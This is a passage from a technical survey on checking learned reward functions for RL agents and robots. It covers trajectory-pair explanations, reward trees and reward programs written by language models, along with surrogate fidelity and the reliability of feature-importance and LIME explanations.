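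Atrey and colleagues object that blurring or masking pixels produces images the game could never generate, for which the network's output may not be meaningful. The same objection applies to a grid full of goal blocks. A strange reward for an impossible transition is harmless as long as the transition stays impossible, and the engineer has to judge whether it will. For example, a second goal block was impossible in CoinFlipGoal but normal in TwoGoals.

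### Pairs of trajectories

Each explanation by Wehner and colleagues shows two short sequences of possible moves from the same starting state, with the average reward per step for each. An agent trained on the learned reward produces one sequence, and a search program produces the other. For example, the delivery robot might drive two squares along the bottom row and break the vase, for an average reward of −0.5, while the alternative goes up and then right, for an average of 0. A person who sees a few such pairs can start to guess what the reward penalises.

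There are a great many possible pairs, so the program scores them on six criteria taken from research on explanation:

| Criterion | What raises a pair's score |
| --- | --- |
| Validity | A large difference between the two average rewards |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings in the two sequences |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and directions of change unlike those in earlier pairs |
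| State importance | A starting state in which the choice of action matters |
| Realisticness | A high reward for the alternative, since a trained agent would seek one |
| Sparsity | Short sequences |

The program rescales each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up with adjustable weights. Some criteria conflict. For example, pairs with very different rewards tend to be longer and less alike. The state importance criterion is meant to favour states in which the agent strongly prefers some actions, but the quantity Wehner and colleagues say they maximize, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is the entropy of the policy, which is highest where the agent has no preference. Either the paper has a sign error or this criterion favours the wrong states.

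To find a good pair, the program adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. From a given state in the agent's run, it works as follows:

1. It chooses a promising or little-explored sequence of actions.
2. It extends the sequence by one action.
3. It completes the sequence with random actions until the episode ends or it draws a special "stop" action.
4. It scores the resulting pair and uses the score to update its estimates for the actions that led there.

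After ten rounds, the first method commits to the best next action and repeats the process from the new state. It does this from every state in the agent's run and keeps the highest-scoring pair. A simpler method, Deviate and Continue, departs from the run for three moves and then follows the agent's policy. A third method generates alternatives at random.

The test environment was a small burning building with seven people to rescue. The true reward was +10 for each person saved and +1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. Wehner and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward from 1,000 expert runs, then generated pairs of sequences to explain it. They used a small neural network in place of human participants. From 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-picked features such as the number of people saved, the network learned to predict the average reward of each sequence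 and the difference within each pair.

On 600 new pairs, the stand-in's predictions correlated best with the learned reward when it was trained on pairs from the Monte Carlo search. Correlations were significantly lower with pairs from Deviate and Continue, and much lower with random pairs. But even the best correlations were no higher than 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variance in the learned reward.

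The ranking of the methods also depended on the learner. When a linear model stood in for a person, correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and Deviate and Continue performed best. That method is also faster, taking about 5 seconds per pair against 15 for the Monte Carlo search. The neural network gained most from pairs with a large difference in reward and little or nothing from short sequences, but Wehner and colleagues expect that people may need short sequences because they can compare only a few features at once.

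It's hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to the explanations. The hand-picked features may have lost information, and the learned reward was itself noisy, often giving different values to situations that looked alike. The experiment covers one reward function in one environment. It also measures prediction, and a learner could predict most rewards well while missing the rare fault an engineer is looking for.

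Examining only possible behaviour can miss faults in a learned reward. In CoinFlipGoal, the goal can disappear only when the agent covers it. The learned reward and the true one agree on everything the agent can do there, so the fault showed up in impossible transitions but could not have been found by comparing trajectories.

### Staged tests of robot reward models

Engineers can also look inside the network. For reward models that score text, *reward-lens* (2026) provides tools that trace a score back to the network's components. Recent studies of models that score robots from camera images have mostly varied the video, the instruction or the camera instead of examining the network's internals.

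*D&A* (2026) describes a simple test of this kind. The researchers gave GPT-5.3 a robot video with the instruction "unfold the shirt", the opposite of the correct one, and asked it to score the progress in each frame. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames. This reward function rewards any motion, so a robot could get a reward by waving its arm. Models like this generally produce reasonable scores when given a correct instruction and an expert's run, so the fault is easy to miss.

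Near misses can also reveal a reward model's errors. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave full marks to a run in which the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but ended up holding it above the towel. Luo and colleagues trace the wrong-drawer failures they found to a similar mistake by the reward model. Most failures make little progress and score low, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so the model scores it well above the others. The researchers found the same pattern with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B.

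*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) stages such cases systematically. One test scores a single run from two cameras, only one of which shows the robot putting a bottle opener in a drawer. Most of the models scored the run lower from the camera that missed that step. In another run, the robot drops a product into the wrong basket. The progress scores from two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, kept rising anyway, and only one specialised model, VLAC-Cut, ended near the correct value of zero. In a third run, the robot fails three times before two flowers stay in a vase. VLAC-Cut's score rose through every failure, while two other models' scores fell each time and ended near the correct value. These are single runs chosen as illustrations, but they show that the choice of test can change which model looks best. An engineer who ran only the wrong-basket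 test would have picked VLAC-Cut and trained her robot on a reward that can rise when it fails.

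## Learning the reward as a classifier or a readable model

An engineer can avoid mismatches between a tree and a reward model by training her robot on the tree itself. Any fault she found in the tree would then be a fault in the robot's actual reward. Researchers have built readable rewards like this as decision trees and as programs. Using a classifier's output as the reward is more common, but most of these classifiers are neural networks that nobody can read.

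### Classifiers as sources of reward

A success classifier is the simplest case. Stanford's lecture slides *Learning Rewards* describe a robot that has to put a pencil case behind a notebook. Somebody collects states in which the robot has succeeded and states in which it hasn't, and trains a classifier to tell them apart, which avoids having to define "behind" in coordinates. The robot then trains with the classifier's output, such as a success probability of 0.9, as its reward.

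Some tasks, such as running, have no final state to recognise. The positive examples can then be all the states and actions in an expert's demonstrations, and the negative examples those of the agent in training. Such a classifier is a discriminator, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's. In adversarial IRL, or AIRL, the reward is one part of the discriminator. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, give its output as:

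D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + π(a|s))

Here r is the learned reward, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's current policy takes action a in state s. Solving for r gives r = log(D / (1 − D)) + log π(a|s). Suppose π(a|s) is 0.25. If D is 0.8, the odds that the example came from the expert are 4 to 1, and the reward is log(4 × 0.25) = 0. If D is 0.5, the reward is log 0.25, or about −1.39.

The preference models from the first section are binary classifiers too, and under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of a person's choice are a difference of rewards:

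log(P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)) = R(A) − R(B)

If people choose clip A over clip B in three comparisons out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, so the clips' summed rewards should differ by log 3, or about 1.10. The labels apply to whole clips, so the rewards for single steps can be any numbers that add up to the right differences. A model can therefore predict the choices well while assigning reward to the wrong steps.

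Klein, Geist and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, obtain a reward from a classifier that predicts an expert's actions. Their algorithm, SCIRL, describes each state by a list of features φ(s). For every state and action, it estimates the discounted sum of features that would follow if the expert took over after that action:

μ(s, a) = E[φ(S₀) + γφ(S₁) + γ²φ(S₂) + ... | S₀ = s, A₀ = a]

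The classifier scores each action by a weighted sum, θ·μ(s, a), and predicts the action with the highest score. If the reward were θ·φ(s), this score would equal the expert's expected return after taking the action. The weights that predict the expert's choices therefore also define a reward, R(s) = θ·φ(s).

In the delivery robot example, the features could count deliveries and breakages, with the robot starting just before the vase. Driving on has a one-in-ten chance of breaking the vase on the first move and delivers the parcel on the second, so μ is (0.9, 0.1). Going round the vase delivers the parcel on the fourth move, so μ is (0.729, 0). If the expert goes round, the classifier predicts this only if its weights make 0.729θ₁ larger than 0.9θ₁ + 0.1θ₂. The penalty for breaking the vase must then be more than 1.71 times the reward for a delivery.

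Klein and colleagues also prove a bound on how much better than the expert an agent could do under the learned reward. Averaged over the states that the expert visits, the gap in expected return is at most:

C / (1 − γ) × (ε_Q + ε_c × 2γR_max / (1 − γ))

Here ε_c is the classifier's error rate, ε_Q is the error from estimating μ, and R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. C is at least 1 and grows if other policies can reach states that the expert rarely visits. With γ at 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, perfect estimates of μ and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 1.8 × C. At an error rate of 10%, the bound is at least 18, which guarantees almost nothing because returns can only lie between −10 and 10. But the result explains why SCIRL is unlikely to return a useless reward of zero everywhere. With four possible actions, all-zero weights would amount to guessing, so the classifier would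 be wrong 75% of the time.

Unlike many IRL methods, SCIRL doesn't have to solve a reinforcement learning problem repeatedly. Its reward is also short enough to read if the features have names.

### Why a classifier can be unreadable and exploitable

SCIRL's reward is readable because it is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Success classifiers, discriminators and preference models are usually not built from such features. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to explain a program that summarises news articles by training an AIRL discriminator on its summaries. The discriminator's reward was itself a neural network, so they had to compute statistics about the rewards it gave to words. The rewards had a normalised mutual information of 0.42 with word frequency, 0.24 with word length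 and 0.20 with part of speech, where 0 means no dependence.

These figures are a post-hoc explanation of a black box, like a tree fitted after training. We can also learn little from them about what makes a summary good. A new summariser trained on the discriminator's rewards scored 14.2 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, while the original scored 42.8. Either the rewards did not capture much of what the original did well, or the new training failed.

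A more practical weakness of a fixed classifier is that an agent will look for states that the classifier scores highly, including states unlike any in the training examples. Suppose the engineer trains a success classifier using photographs of the delivery robot at the desk with the parcel delivered as successes and photographs of empty corridors as failures. A classifier that only detects a desk would be right on every example. The robot could then earn full reward by parking in front of the desk with the parcel still on board.

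Stanford suggests adding the states that the agent visits to the negative examples and retraining the classifier as the agent learns. Parking at the desk would soon stop earning reward. Successful deliveries would also become negatives, but this does limited harm if each training batch contains equal numbers of positives and negatives. If a share q of the agent's states are successes that look like the original examples, the ideal classifier gives them a probability of 1 / (1 + q). That is 0.83 when q is 0.2, and it falls to 0.5 only when the agent always succeeds.

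The guarantee is weaker if the agent specialises. Suppose half the examples show a parcel on the left of the desk and half on the right, and the robot always puts it on the left. The classifier's ideal output for a parcel on the left is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.33. The approach can still work in practice. The slides cite a robot experiment with 50 demonstrations in which direct imitation succeeded 26% of the time and training on a learned classifier succeeded 62% of the time.

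Retraining the classifier makes the reward harder to read, because the reward changes throughout training. An engineer who checked the classifier before training would have to check it again after each update.

### Growing a reward tree from comparisons

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, restrict the reward to a decision tree from the start. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, and each leaf gives a fixed reward. Ordinary gradient training can't adjust such tests, so they build the tree in stages:

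1. People compare pairs of runs, and the program gives every run a score that fits those choices as well as possible.
2. It divides each run's score equally among its steps.
3. The reward in a leaf is the average of these shares over all the steps that fall in the leaf.
4. The program adds the test that most reduces the variation within leaves, and repeats this until the tree reaches a size limit.
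5. It removes tests one at a time and keeps the version that best predicts the comparisons, with a small penalty for every leaf.

Suppose one ten-step run scores 10 and another scores −10, so their steps average 1 and −1. If the good run spends two steps in a leaf and the bad run spends six, the leaf's reward is (2 × 1 + 6 × −1) / 8 = −0.5. The calculation is easy to follow, but a leaf gets a high value if good runs often pass through it, even when passing through it did nothing to make them good.

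Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks, using about 600 comparisons for each, or roughly an hour of a person's time. When a program used the true reward to make the comparisons, agents trained on the trees did about as well as agents trained on the true reward in two tasks and slightly worse in the other two. Bewley and Lecue then learned trees from comparisons made by 62 people. These trees worked well for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but failed in a maze and in RoboCar, where a car has to reach a goal.

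The RoboCar tree showed why. Its first two tests sensibly gave the car 0.61 per step for being very close to the goal. Further away, the tree penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor around its starting height. Inside that corridor, it gave up to 0.25 per step for having the goal behind the car. The car always started facing right, so most successful runs in the data had gone straight ahead, and the tree had learned to reward the corridor as well as the goal. In one late episode, the car drove straight ahead for all 200 steps with the goal behind it, yet the episode ranked in the top tenth by learned reward.

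Bewley and Lecue examined this tree after seeing the car fail, so the case is stronger evidence that reading a tree helps diagnose a failure than that it would have prevented this one. In a second example, one person made comparisons while the spacecraft agent learned. The first tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. When the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the new tree penalised descending faster than a threshold speed, and the landings became softer.

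Unlike the first study, *Reward Learning with Trees*, by Bewley and four co-authors, tested the trees against neural reward models. It used three simulated aircraft tasks, with 1,000 comparisons that a program made from a known true reward. It also changed how the tree grows, so that each new test reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong rather than the variation within leaves.

They measured regret on a scale where 0 means that the agent did as well as one with access to the true reward, and 1 means that it did as badly as a random policy. The medians over ten repeats were:

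| Task | Neural network | Tree, new method | Tree, old method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow another aircraft in formation | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase a turning aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land on a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

A negative value means that the learned reward trained a better agent than the true one did, perhaps because it gave more guidance along the way. The trees did worst on the task with the simplest true reward, a weighted sum of features. A tree can only approximate a steady slope with steps, so a weighted sum would probably have been more accurate and easier to read. For following and landing, the new trees predicted the comparisons better than the networks but trained worse agents.

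The best tree for the chase task had 17 leaves. It included the altitude limit of 50, below which the true reward is strongly negative, and agents trained on it broke the limit in only eight of 500 runs. It missed the ideal distance of 20 to the other aircraft, since the lowest distance threshold in the tree was 43.3. It also used features that the true reward doesn't use, such as closing speed. Agents trained on the tree still did slightly better than those trained on the true reward.

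The engineer can also trace each value in such a tree back to its evidence. The leaf for flying too low drew on 30 steps from four runs. In all 49 comparisons between a run that visited this leaf and one that visited the neighbouring leaf above the limit, the run that stayed out of the low leaf won. Another leaf rested on a single step of one good run, when the aircraft was far from its target, so the engineer has reason to distrust that leaf's reward. With a neural network, the engineer has no comparable way to find the examples behind one part of the reward.

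### Differentiable decision trees

Growing a tree in stages requires features that somebody has defined. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown use trees that can learn from images. Each test gives a probability of going left instead of a yes or no:

p = σ(β(w·x + b))

Here x is the input, w and b are learned numbers, β controls how sharp the test is, and σ converts any number into a probability. The chance P of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it, and the reward is the average over all leaves, weighted by P. Every part of this calculation changes smoothly, so a program can adjust the whole tree at once to fit people's comparisons.

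After training, the engineer can keep this average, called the soft reward, or use the value of the most probable leaf, called the hard reward. If an input has a 60% chance of reaching a leaf worth 0 and a 40% chance of reaching one worth 1, the soft reward is 0.4 and the hard reward is 0. She can trace only the hard reward to a single path.

Kalra and Brown tested the trees on CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole; on grids of handwritten digits, where each square is worth the digit it shows; and on two Atari games. The table gives agents' returns on the true reward. For Atari, it gives the average of the middle half of the results for the better of two versions of each tree.

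| Task | Neural reward | Soft tree | Hard tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole, usual start (maximum 200) | 156.3 | 190.9 | 200.0 |
| CartPole, start at the edge of the track | 20.7 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| Digits 0 to 3 (% of best possible) | 99.5 | 98.1 | 95.3 |
| Digits 0 to 9 (% of best possible) | 97.7 | 97.3 | 92.9 |
| Breakout | 48.9 | 29.3 | 16.6 |
| Beam Rider | 254.9 | 94.9 | 64.1 |

The true reward in CartPole requires an upright pole and a cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The learned tree had only three tests, and plots showed that they depended mostly on the pole's angle and that none captured the limits on the cart's position. In the training runs, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached those limits, so the comparisons contained little evidence about position. An agent that starts in the centre can still earn a perfect score. When agents started at the edge, those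 trained on the tree or the neural reward failed, while those trained on the true reward averaged 172.0. This is the strongest evidence for readable rewards in these studies, because a reader can see that the tree lacks the position rule before any agent trains on it.

Treating rewards as classes lowered performance on the digit grids. The results in the table come from trees whose leaves can return any number between a minimum and a maximum. When each leaf was limited to a fixed list of rewards, performance fell to 71.7% for digits 0 to 3 and 79.6% for digits 0 to 9. For digits 0 to 3, the hard version of that tree returned only 0 or 3, never 1 or 2.

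For the Atari games, Kalra and Brown looked at the frames most and least likely to go left at each test in the tree. The Breakout tree seemed to reward missing bricks, although the true reward is for hitting them. In Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships, the tree gave a reward of 0 to frames in which an enemy had just exploded. The explosion makes a yellow flash, and the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, so the model may have failed to tell the two apart. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side and never fired. Agents trained on the neural reward did the same, but the researchers found that problem only by training the agents and watching them.

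### Rewards written as code

GRACE, the method that Sapora and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in January 2026, has a language model write the reward as a Python program. It works from demonstrations, without a description of the task:

1. The language model reads some of the expert's states and writes several reward functions.
2. A program scores each function by how well the AIRL discriminator built from it separates the expert's states from the negative examples.
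3. The language model receives one of the better functions, some states that it scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and writes a corrected version.
4. The program keeps the best functions and repeats the third step, for up to 100 rounds.
5. If necessary, an agent trains on the best function, and the states it visits become further negative examples.

GRACE also turns a classifier into a reward, but it uses code instead of the neural network. The fifth step is the remedy for exploitation described earlier.

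On BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball", Sapora and colleagues compared GRACE with GAIL, an adversarial method that uses a neural discriminator. GRACE had eight expert demonstrations per task and GAIL had 2,000. In a task with two doors to open in order, agents succeeded every time with GRACE and 37% of the time with GAIL. Over many tasks at once, the success rates were 92% with GRACE, 31% with GAIL and 95% with the true reward. GRACE sometimes did better than the true reward, and in a task of going to a door the rates were 99% with GRACE and 74% with the true reward. GRACE's programs can reward an agent for getting closer to the target, while the true reward is given only for success.

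The results were less one-sided on four simulated robots with continuous movements. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents trained with GRACE averaged a return of 2,143, slightly above those trained with the neural methods and slightly below those trained on the true reward. For Humanoid, the most complex body, GRACE's best average was 5,921, while GAIL and AIRL both exceeded 6,500 with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggled with the long lists of numbers describing the humanoid's state.

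Some faults in these programs are easy to see. An early BabyAI reward returned 100 whenever no matching object was visible, with a comment that the agent must have picked it up. Michaud and colleagues found nearly the same fault in a neural network that rewarded hiding the goal, but they needed saliency maps and hand-made transitions to identify it. In the BabyAI program the fault takes up two lines, and a later version returns 0 instead. In the task with two doors, GRACE often proposed rewards that didn't depend on the order in which the doors were opened. In a task that required sorting objects into rooms, it sometimes rewarded dropping them anywhere. An engineer could notice the missing condition in either case, and Sapora and colleagues report that adding a suitable negative example fixes such errors.

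### Does readability cost performance?

The Atari results are the clearest evidence that using a tree for the reward can reduce performance. Hard trees, the only ones with a traceable reward, achieved about a third of the neural reward's score in Breakout and a quarter in Beam Rider. Soft trees also fell well short. The gap was much smaller in the aircraft tasks, and in CartPole the hard tree did better than the network. Noisy or scarce comparisons also tended to narrow the gap in the aircraft tasks, so results with perfect data may overstate a neural network's advantage when it learns from human judgements.

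GRACE's results seem to show that making a reward readable can improve performance rather than reduce it, but the BabyAI comparison with GAIL was uneven. GRACE's programs read the grid as a table of codes for objects and colours, whereas GAIL's neural network worked from pictures. The language model may also have seen similar tasks in its training data. Sapora and colleagues designed three new levels to address this, and GRACE did less well on them. On one level, agents succeeded 35% of the time with GRACE's reward and 79% with the true reward. GRACE matched the true reward on the other two, but agents almost never succeeded with either. It still did at least as well as GAIL on all three.

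Using a readable reward model instead of a neural one seems to reduce performance only a little when a few named quantities determine the reward, but a lot when the model must first recognise objects in an image. The engineer also has to weigh that loss against the risk of a fault she can't see in the neural model. For example, a neural reward that earns more points in Beam Rider is of limited use if the agents trained on it never fire.

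### Opaque features and long programs

A short tree can still be hard to read if its tests are obscure. In the Atari trees, every test is a small neural network applied to four frames of a game. A label such as "missing bricks" is the researchers' guess from a few frames, and needs the same testing as a guess from a saliency map. More tests also make a tree harder to read. The tree for digits 0 to 9 had 15 tests, with up to four on each path, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to say exactly how it sorted the digits.

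Code has the same weakness when its inputs have no names. The Hopper reward is about 35 lines of simple arithmetic on inputs such as "state[0]" and "state[1]". One comment describes a bonus for negative values of feature 0, which the language model had found to be typical of the expert. But the next line adds twice the value when it is negative, which lowers the reward. Combined with two later lines, this contributes −2.5 to the reward when the feature is −1 and −2 when it is +1. The program therefore penalises the expert's typical values more than their opposites, and an engineer who trusted the comments would believe the reverse. Agents trained on this kind of reward still did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, so their performance did not reveal the problem.

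The GRACE program for setting a phone's timer has meaningful names but runs to about 220 lines. One function searches the screen's text for a duration such as "5 minutes 30 seconds" before checking that the timer is open. If the duration matches the request, the program returns 100, its highest reward. As printed, it would give the full reward to an agent that typed the right phrase into a search box in another app. The negative examples came from apps such as Calculator and Settings, which probably never displayed the requested time, so a high score on the training examples wouldn't have exposed the problem. Sapora and colleagues report no agent that did this. A careful reader can find the fault, but only by following the order of several functions.

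In all these studies the readers were researchers, who usually knew the true reward and so knew what to look for. The studies did not test whether other people would notice the same faults.

For tasks that depend on images, Sapora and colleagues propose programs that call trained object detectors or leave one hard part of the reward to a small neural network. The delivery robot's reward could then contain the rule "if the vase is broken, subtract 1", with a neural classifier detecting broken vases in camera images. The engineer could read the rule but not the classifier, and the robot might learn to break vases where the camera can't see them. She would at least know to test the classifier, and could show it broken vases from many angles before training the robot.

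## How closely the simple model must match the reward

An engineer can't always replace a neural reward function with a readable one. The network may recognise objects that no short decision tree could, or another company may own it and return only scores. She can still fit a tree to the network's scores, as Russell and Santos proposed, but she must then decide how closely the tree has to match them.

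### A tree that is 98% right

The usual measure is fidelity, the agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the original's on a stated set of inputs. For labels, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use the share of held-out inputs on which the two agree. For numbers, a common choice is:

R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

Here f is the original and g is the surrogate. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always returning the average.

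The earlier sample of 100 transitions has 90 rewards of 0, eight deliveries worth +1 and two broken vases worth −1. If the engineer allows the tree only one test, the software picks the delivery test, and the tree predicts +1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else. It is right on 98 of the 100 transitions but has no test for the vase. She could easily conclude that the reward function ignores broken vases.

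The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because a tree with no tests at all, which always predicts 0, would score 90%. It would also stay at 98% whatever the reward for breaking the vase, whereas R² depends on the size of the missed reward:

| Reward for breaking the vase | Accuracy | R² | Broken vases predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 98% | 0.79 | 0 of 2 |
| −10 | 98% | 0.03 | 0 of 2 |
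| +5 | 98% | 0.09 | 0 of 2 |

A surrogate with a high R² can still miss something important. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate that matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. On the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the surrogate 0.67, and a linear model fitted directly to the data 0.78. The network's advantage over a linear model was in the small part of its predictions that the surrogate missed.

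Fidelity also varies from one region of the data to another. In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh's surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 in the middle of the income range and 0.29 in the poorest tenth. Both experiments were small and used linear surrogates, and a tree might have done better in each. They still show why an engineer shouldn't assume that the overall fidelity holds for every part of the reward.

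She could raise the figure by using a more flexible surrogate, but it would be somewhat harder to read. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) studied networks that score pieces of writing, which is close to what a reward model for text does. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, reproduced the scores of new texts with an R² between 0.81 and 0.95, while small linear models fitted poorly. A random forest is too large to read in full, so the researchers had to explain it with SHAP, another measure of feature importance.

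### The ranking depends on the sample

An engineer who ranks features by Gini importance faces a different problem, which remains even when the tree makes no mistakes. In the sample above, a full tree gives delivery an importance of 0.79 and the vase 0.21. Now suppose that she samples a clumsier robot and gets 72 rewards of 0, eight deliveries and 20 broken vases. The impurity of this sample is:

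1 − (0.72² + 0.08² + 0.20²) = 0.4352

The vase test now removes the most impurity, 0.2912, so it goes at the top of the tree. The delivery test removes the remaining 0.1440. The vase therefore gets an importance of 0.67 and delivery gets 0.33. The ranking has reversed, although the reward function is the same and both trees reproduce it perfectly.

Columns that vary together can also change the ranking. For example, a column for entering the desk's square and one for delivering the parcel contain the same values in ordinary runs. A single tree needs only one of them, so the other gets an importance of 0. *Generalizing Gain Penalization for Feature Selection in Tree-based Models* (2020) calls this masking, and notes that a column may never appear in a tree because its splits are slightly worse than another column's, then become prominent once that other column is removed.

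A random forest tends to split the importance among correlated features instead. If the engineer's table had four columns that recorded the delivery in different ways, and the trees chose among them equally often, each would get about 0.20. The vase, at 0.21, would rank first. In simulated data where some features were more strongly correlated than others, *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) found that the highest average importance went to features that had no effect on the outcome.

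Bastani and colleagues found correlated features in a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The simulation always started from a similar position, so the cart's position and velocity were closely related, and the controller could use either to choose an action. A reward model trained on similar runs could also use either to predict reward. A ranking of features by importance could then put position above velocity, or the reverse, for reasons that have little to do with what people wanted.

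### Small errors that add up

As with the robot that drove in circles for 0.2 a move, small amounts can add up over many steps. A surrogate can therefore match every single reward closely and still lead the engineer to expect the wrong behaviour. Suppose that the robot can wait, that waiting earns nothing, and that the discount factor is 0.99. A tree wrongly assigns 0.02 to each step of waiting. Under the tree, waiting forever is worth:

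0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0

A delivery ends the episode and is worth at most 1. An engineer who worked out the best policy from the tree would predict that the robot never delivers the parcel, even though delivering it earns more under the actual reward function. Yet if all 90 zero-reward transitions in the first sample were waits, and the tree were right about everything else, the average error would be 0.018 and R² would be above 0.99.

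A regression tree can produce an error like this because it assigns each leaf the average reward of its transitions. A leaf that mixes 49 waits with one delivery returns 0.02 for all 50.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, study how errors in a model of an MDP affect the value of a policy. If the transition probabilities are correct and no expected reward is wrong by more than ε, the value of any policy is wrong by at most:

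ε / (1 − γ)

Their paper improves the bound for errors in the transition probabilities, but this limit can't be lower when only the reward is wrong. A robot that waits forever reaches the limit exactly, because it repeats the same error on every step. With γ at 0.9, the same tree would value waiting at only 0.2, and the error would be harmless. So whether a tree is close enough depends partly on the discount factor, which the usual measures of fidelity don't include.

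How closely the tree must match the reward also depends on how close the competing policies are in expected return. In the original office, with γ at 0.9, the direct route beats the detour by only 0.064. If each of the tree's rewards can be wrong by up to ε, the return of the three-move direct route can be wrong by up to 2.71ε and that of the five-move detour by up to 4.10ε. The tree is certain to rank the routes correctly only if ε is below 0.064 / 6.81, or about 0.009. This bound assumes the worst case, and real errors often cancel out or fall on transitions that neither route uses, but it is a much stricter standard than being right on 98% of transitions.

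### When the two rankings agree

Russell and Santos's check that the global and local rankings agree can also mislead the engineer. For the tree with only a delivery test, the Gini importances are 1 for delivery and 0 for the vase, the row and the column. If the engineer runs LIME on that tree with the four altered cases from the earlier example, the weights have the same values. The correlation between the rankings is therefore 1, even though the explanation leaves out the vase.

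If she runs LIME on the reward function instead, delivery and the vase tie for first place, and the correlation drops to 0.58. This would be a useful warning, but it appears only if LIME makes altered copies in which the vase breaks. Common versions of LIME draw the altered values from the statistics of the sample, so if no vase breaks in the sample, the vase column never changes and both methods rank it as irrelevant.

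The correlation can also change when the reward function stays the same. Suppose LIME ranks the features in the order delivery, vase, row, column, and a tree trained on one sample does too, so the correlation is 1. If a tree trained on a second sample ranks vase above delivery, the correlation falls to 0.8, but neither number measures how well the explanation matches the reward.

LIME adds randomness of its own. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest to classify tumours as benign or malignant, then ran LIME 100 times on the same case, using 1,000 altered copies of that case each time. Each explanation listed five features, but only three appeared consistently, and their order varied.

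The problem was worse for a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from 600 inputs per patient. Zhou and colleagues compared repeated explanations in pairs, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. For the top five features, the average was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another, so two lists typically shared about two features.

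More sampling fixes much of this. Zhou and colleagues' version of LIME keeps adding altered copies until a statistical test shows that the next feature's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, or until it reaches a limit. With up to 100,000 copies, the two averages rose to 1.0 and 0.78. An engineer can usually score this many copies with a reward function, because scoring a transition takes little computation.

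A stable explanation can still be wrong. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used LIME's explanations of positive predictions as rules for classifying other cases. On three lending data sets, the rules had false positive rates of 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3%. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, found that methods for explaining tree-based models gave estimates of feature importance that differed noticeably in size and even in sign. When two rankings agree poorly, the cause may therefore be the methods rather than anything odd in the reward.

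The software can introduce errors too. While developing the tests in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the researchers read the wrong entry in LIME's output, which reversed every local model. They noticed the error because the fidelity was negative, and they added a permanent check that runs LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one feature. An engineer could make a similar check by first running LIME on the robot's handwritten reward.

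All of this assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the engineer. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that the builder of a biased classifier can make its LIME explanations look harmless. This matters if she gets her reward model from a supplier who doesn't want her to find faults.

Even a reliable ranking of features may miss a fault that a reader of the decision tree would see. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a model of diabetes risk. In one branch, for patients over 50 with high cholesterol, any of several unrelated diagnoses led to a prediction of low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had simply seen a doctor recently and received advice. None of the features in that branch was among the 40 most influential in the original model, because they mattered only for this group.

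### Better samples and better scores

The engineer can improve both the data she fits the tree to and the way she scores the match. As a tree grows, fewer examples reach each branch, so the later tests are based on very little data. Bastani and colleagues address this by generating more examples. Their program first fits a probability distribution to the original inputs. Before adding a test to a branch, it draws new inputs from this distribution that would reach the branch and labels them by running the black box.

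The resulting trees matched the black box better than standard trees on all 12 problems in one comparison, though often by a small margin. For a policy that drives the underpowered car up its hill, their actions matched the policy's 81.3% of the time, against 78.6% for standard trees. They were also more stable than trees from an older method that generates new data too. With 20,000 samples, two trees extracted from the diabetes model had the same test at 67% of corresponding positions, compared with 25% for the older method.

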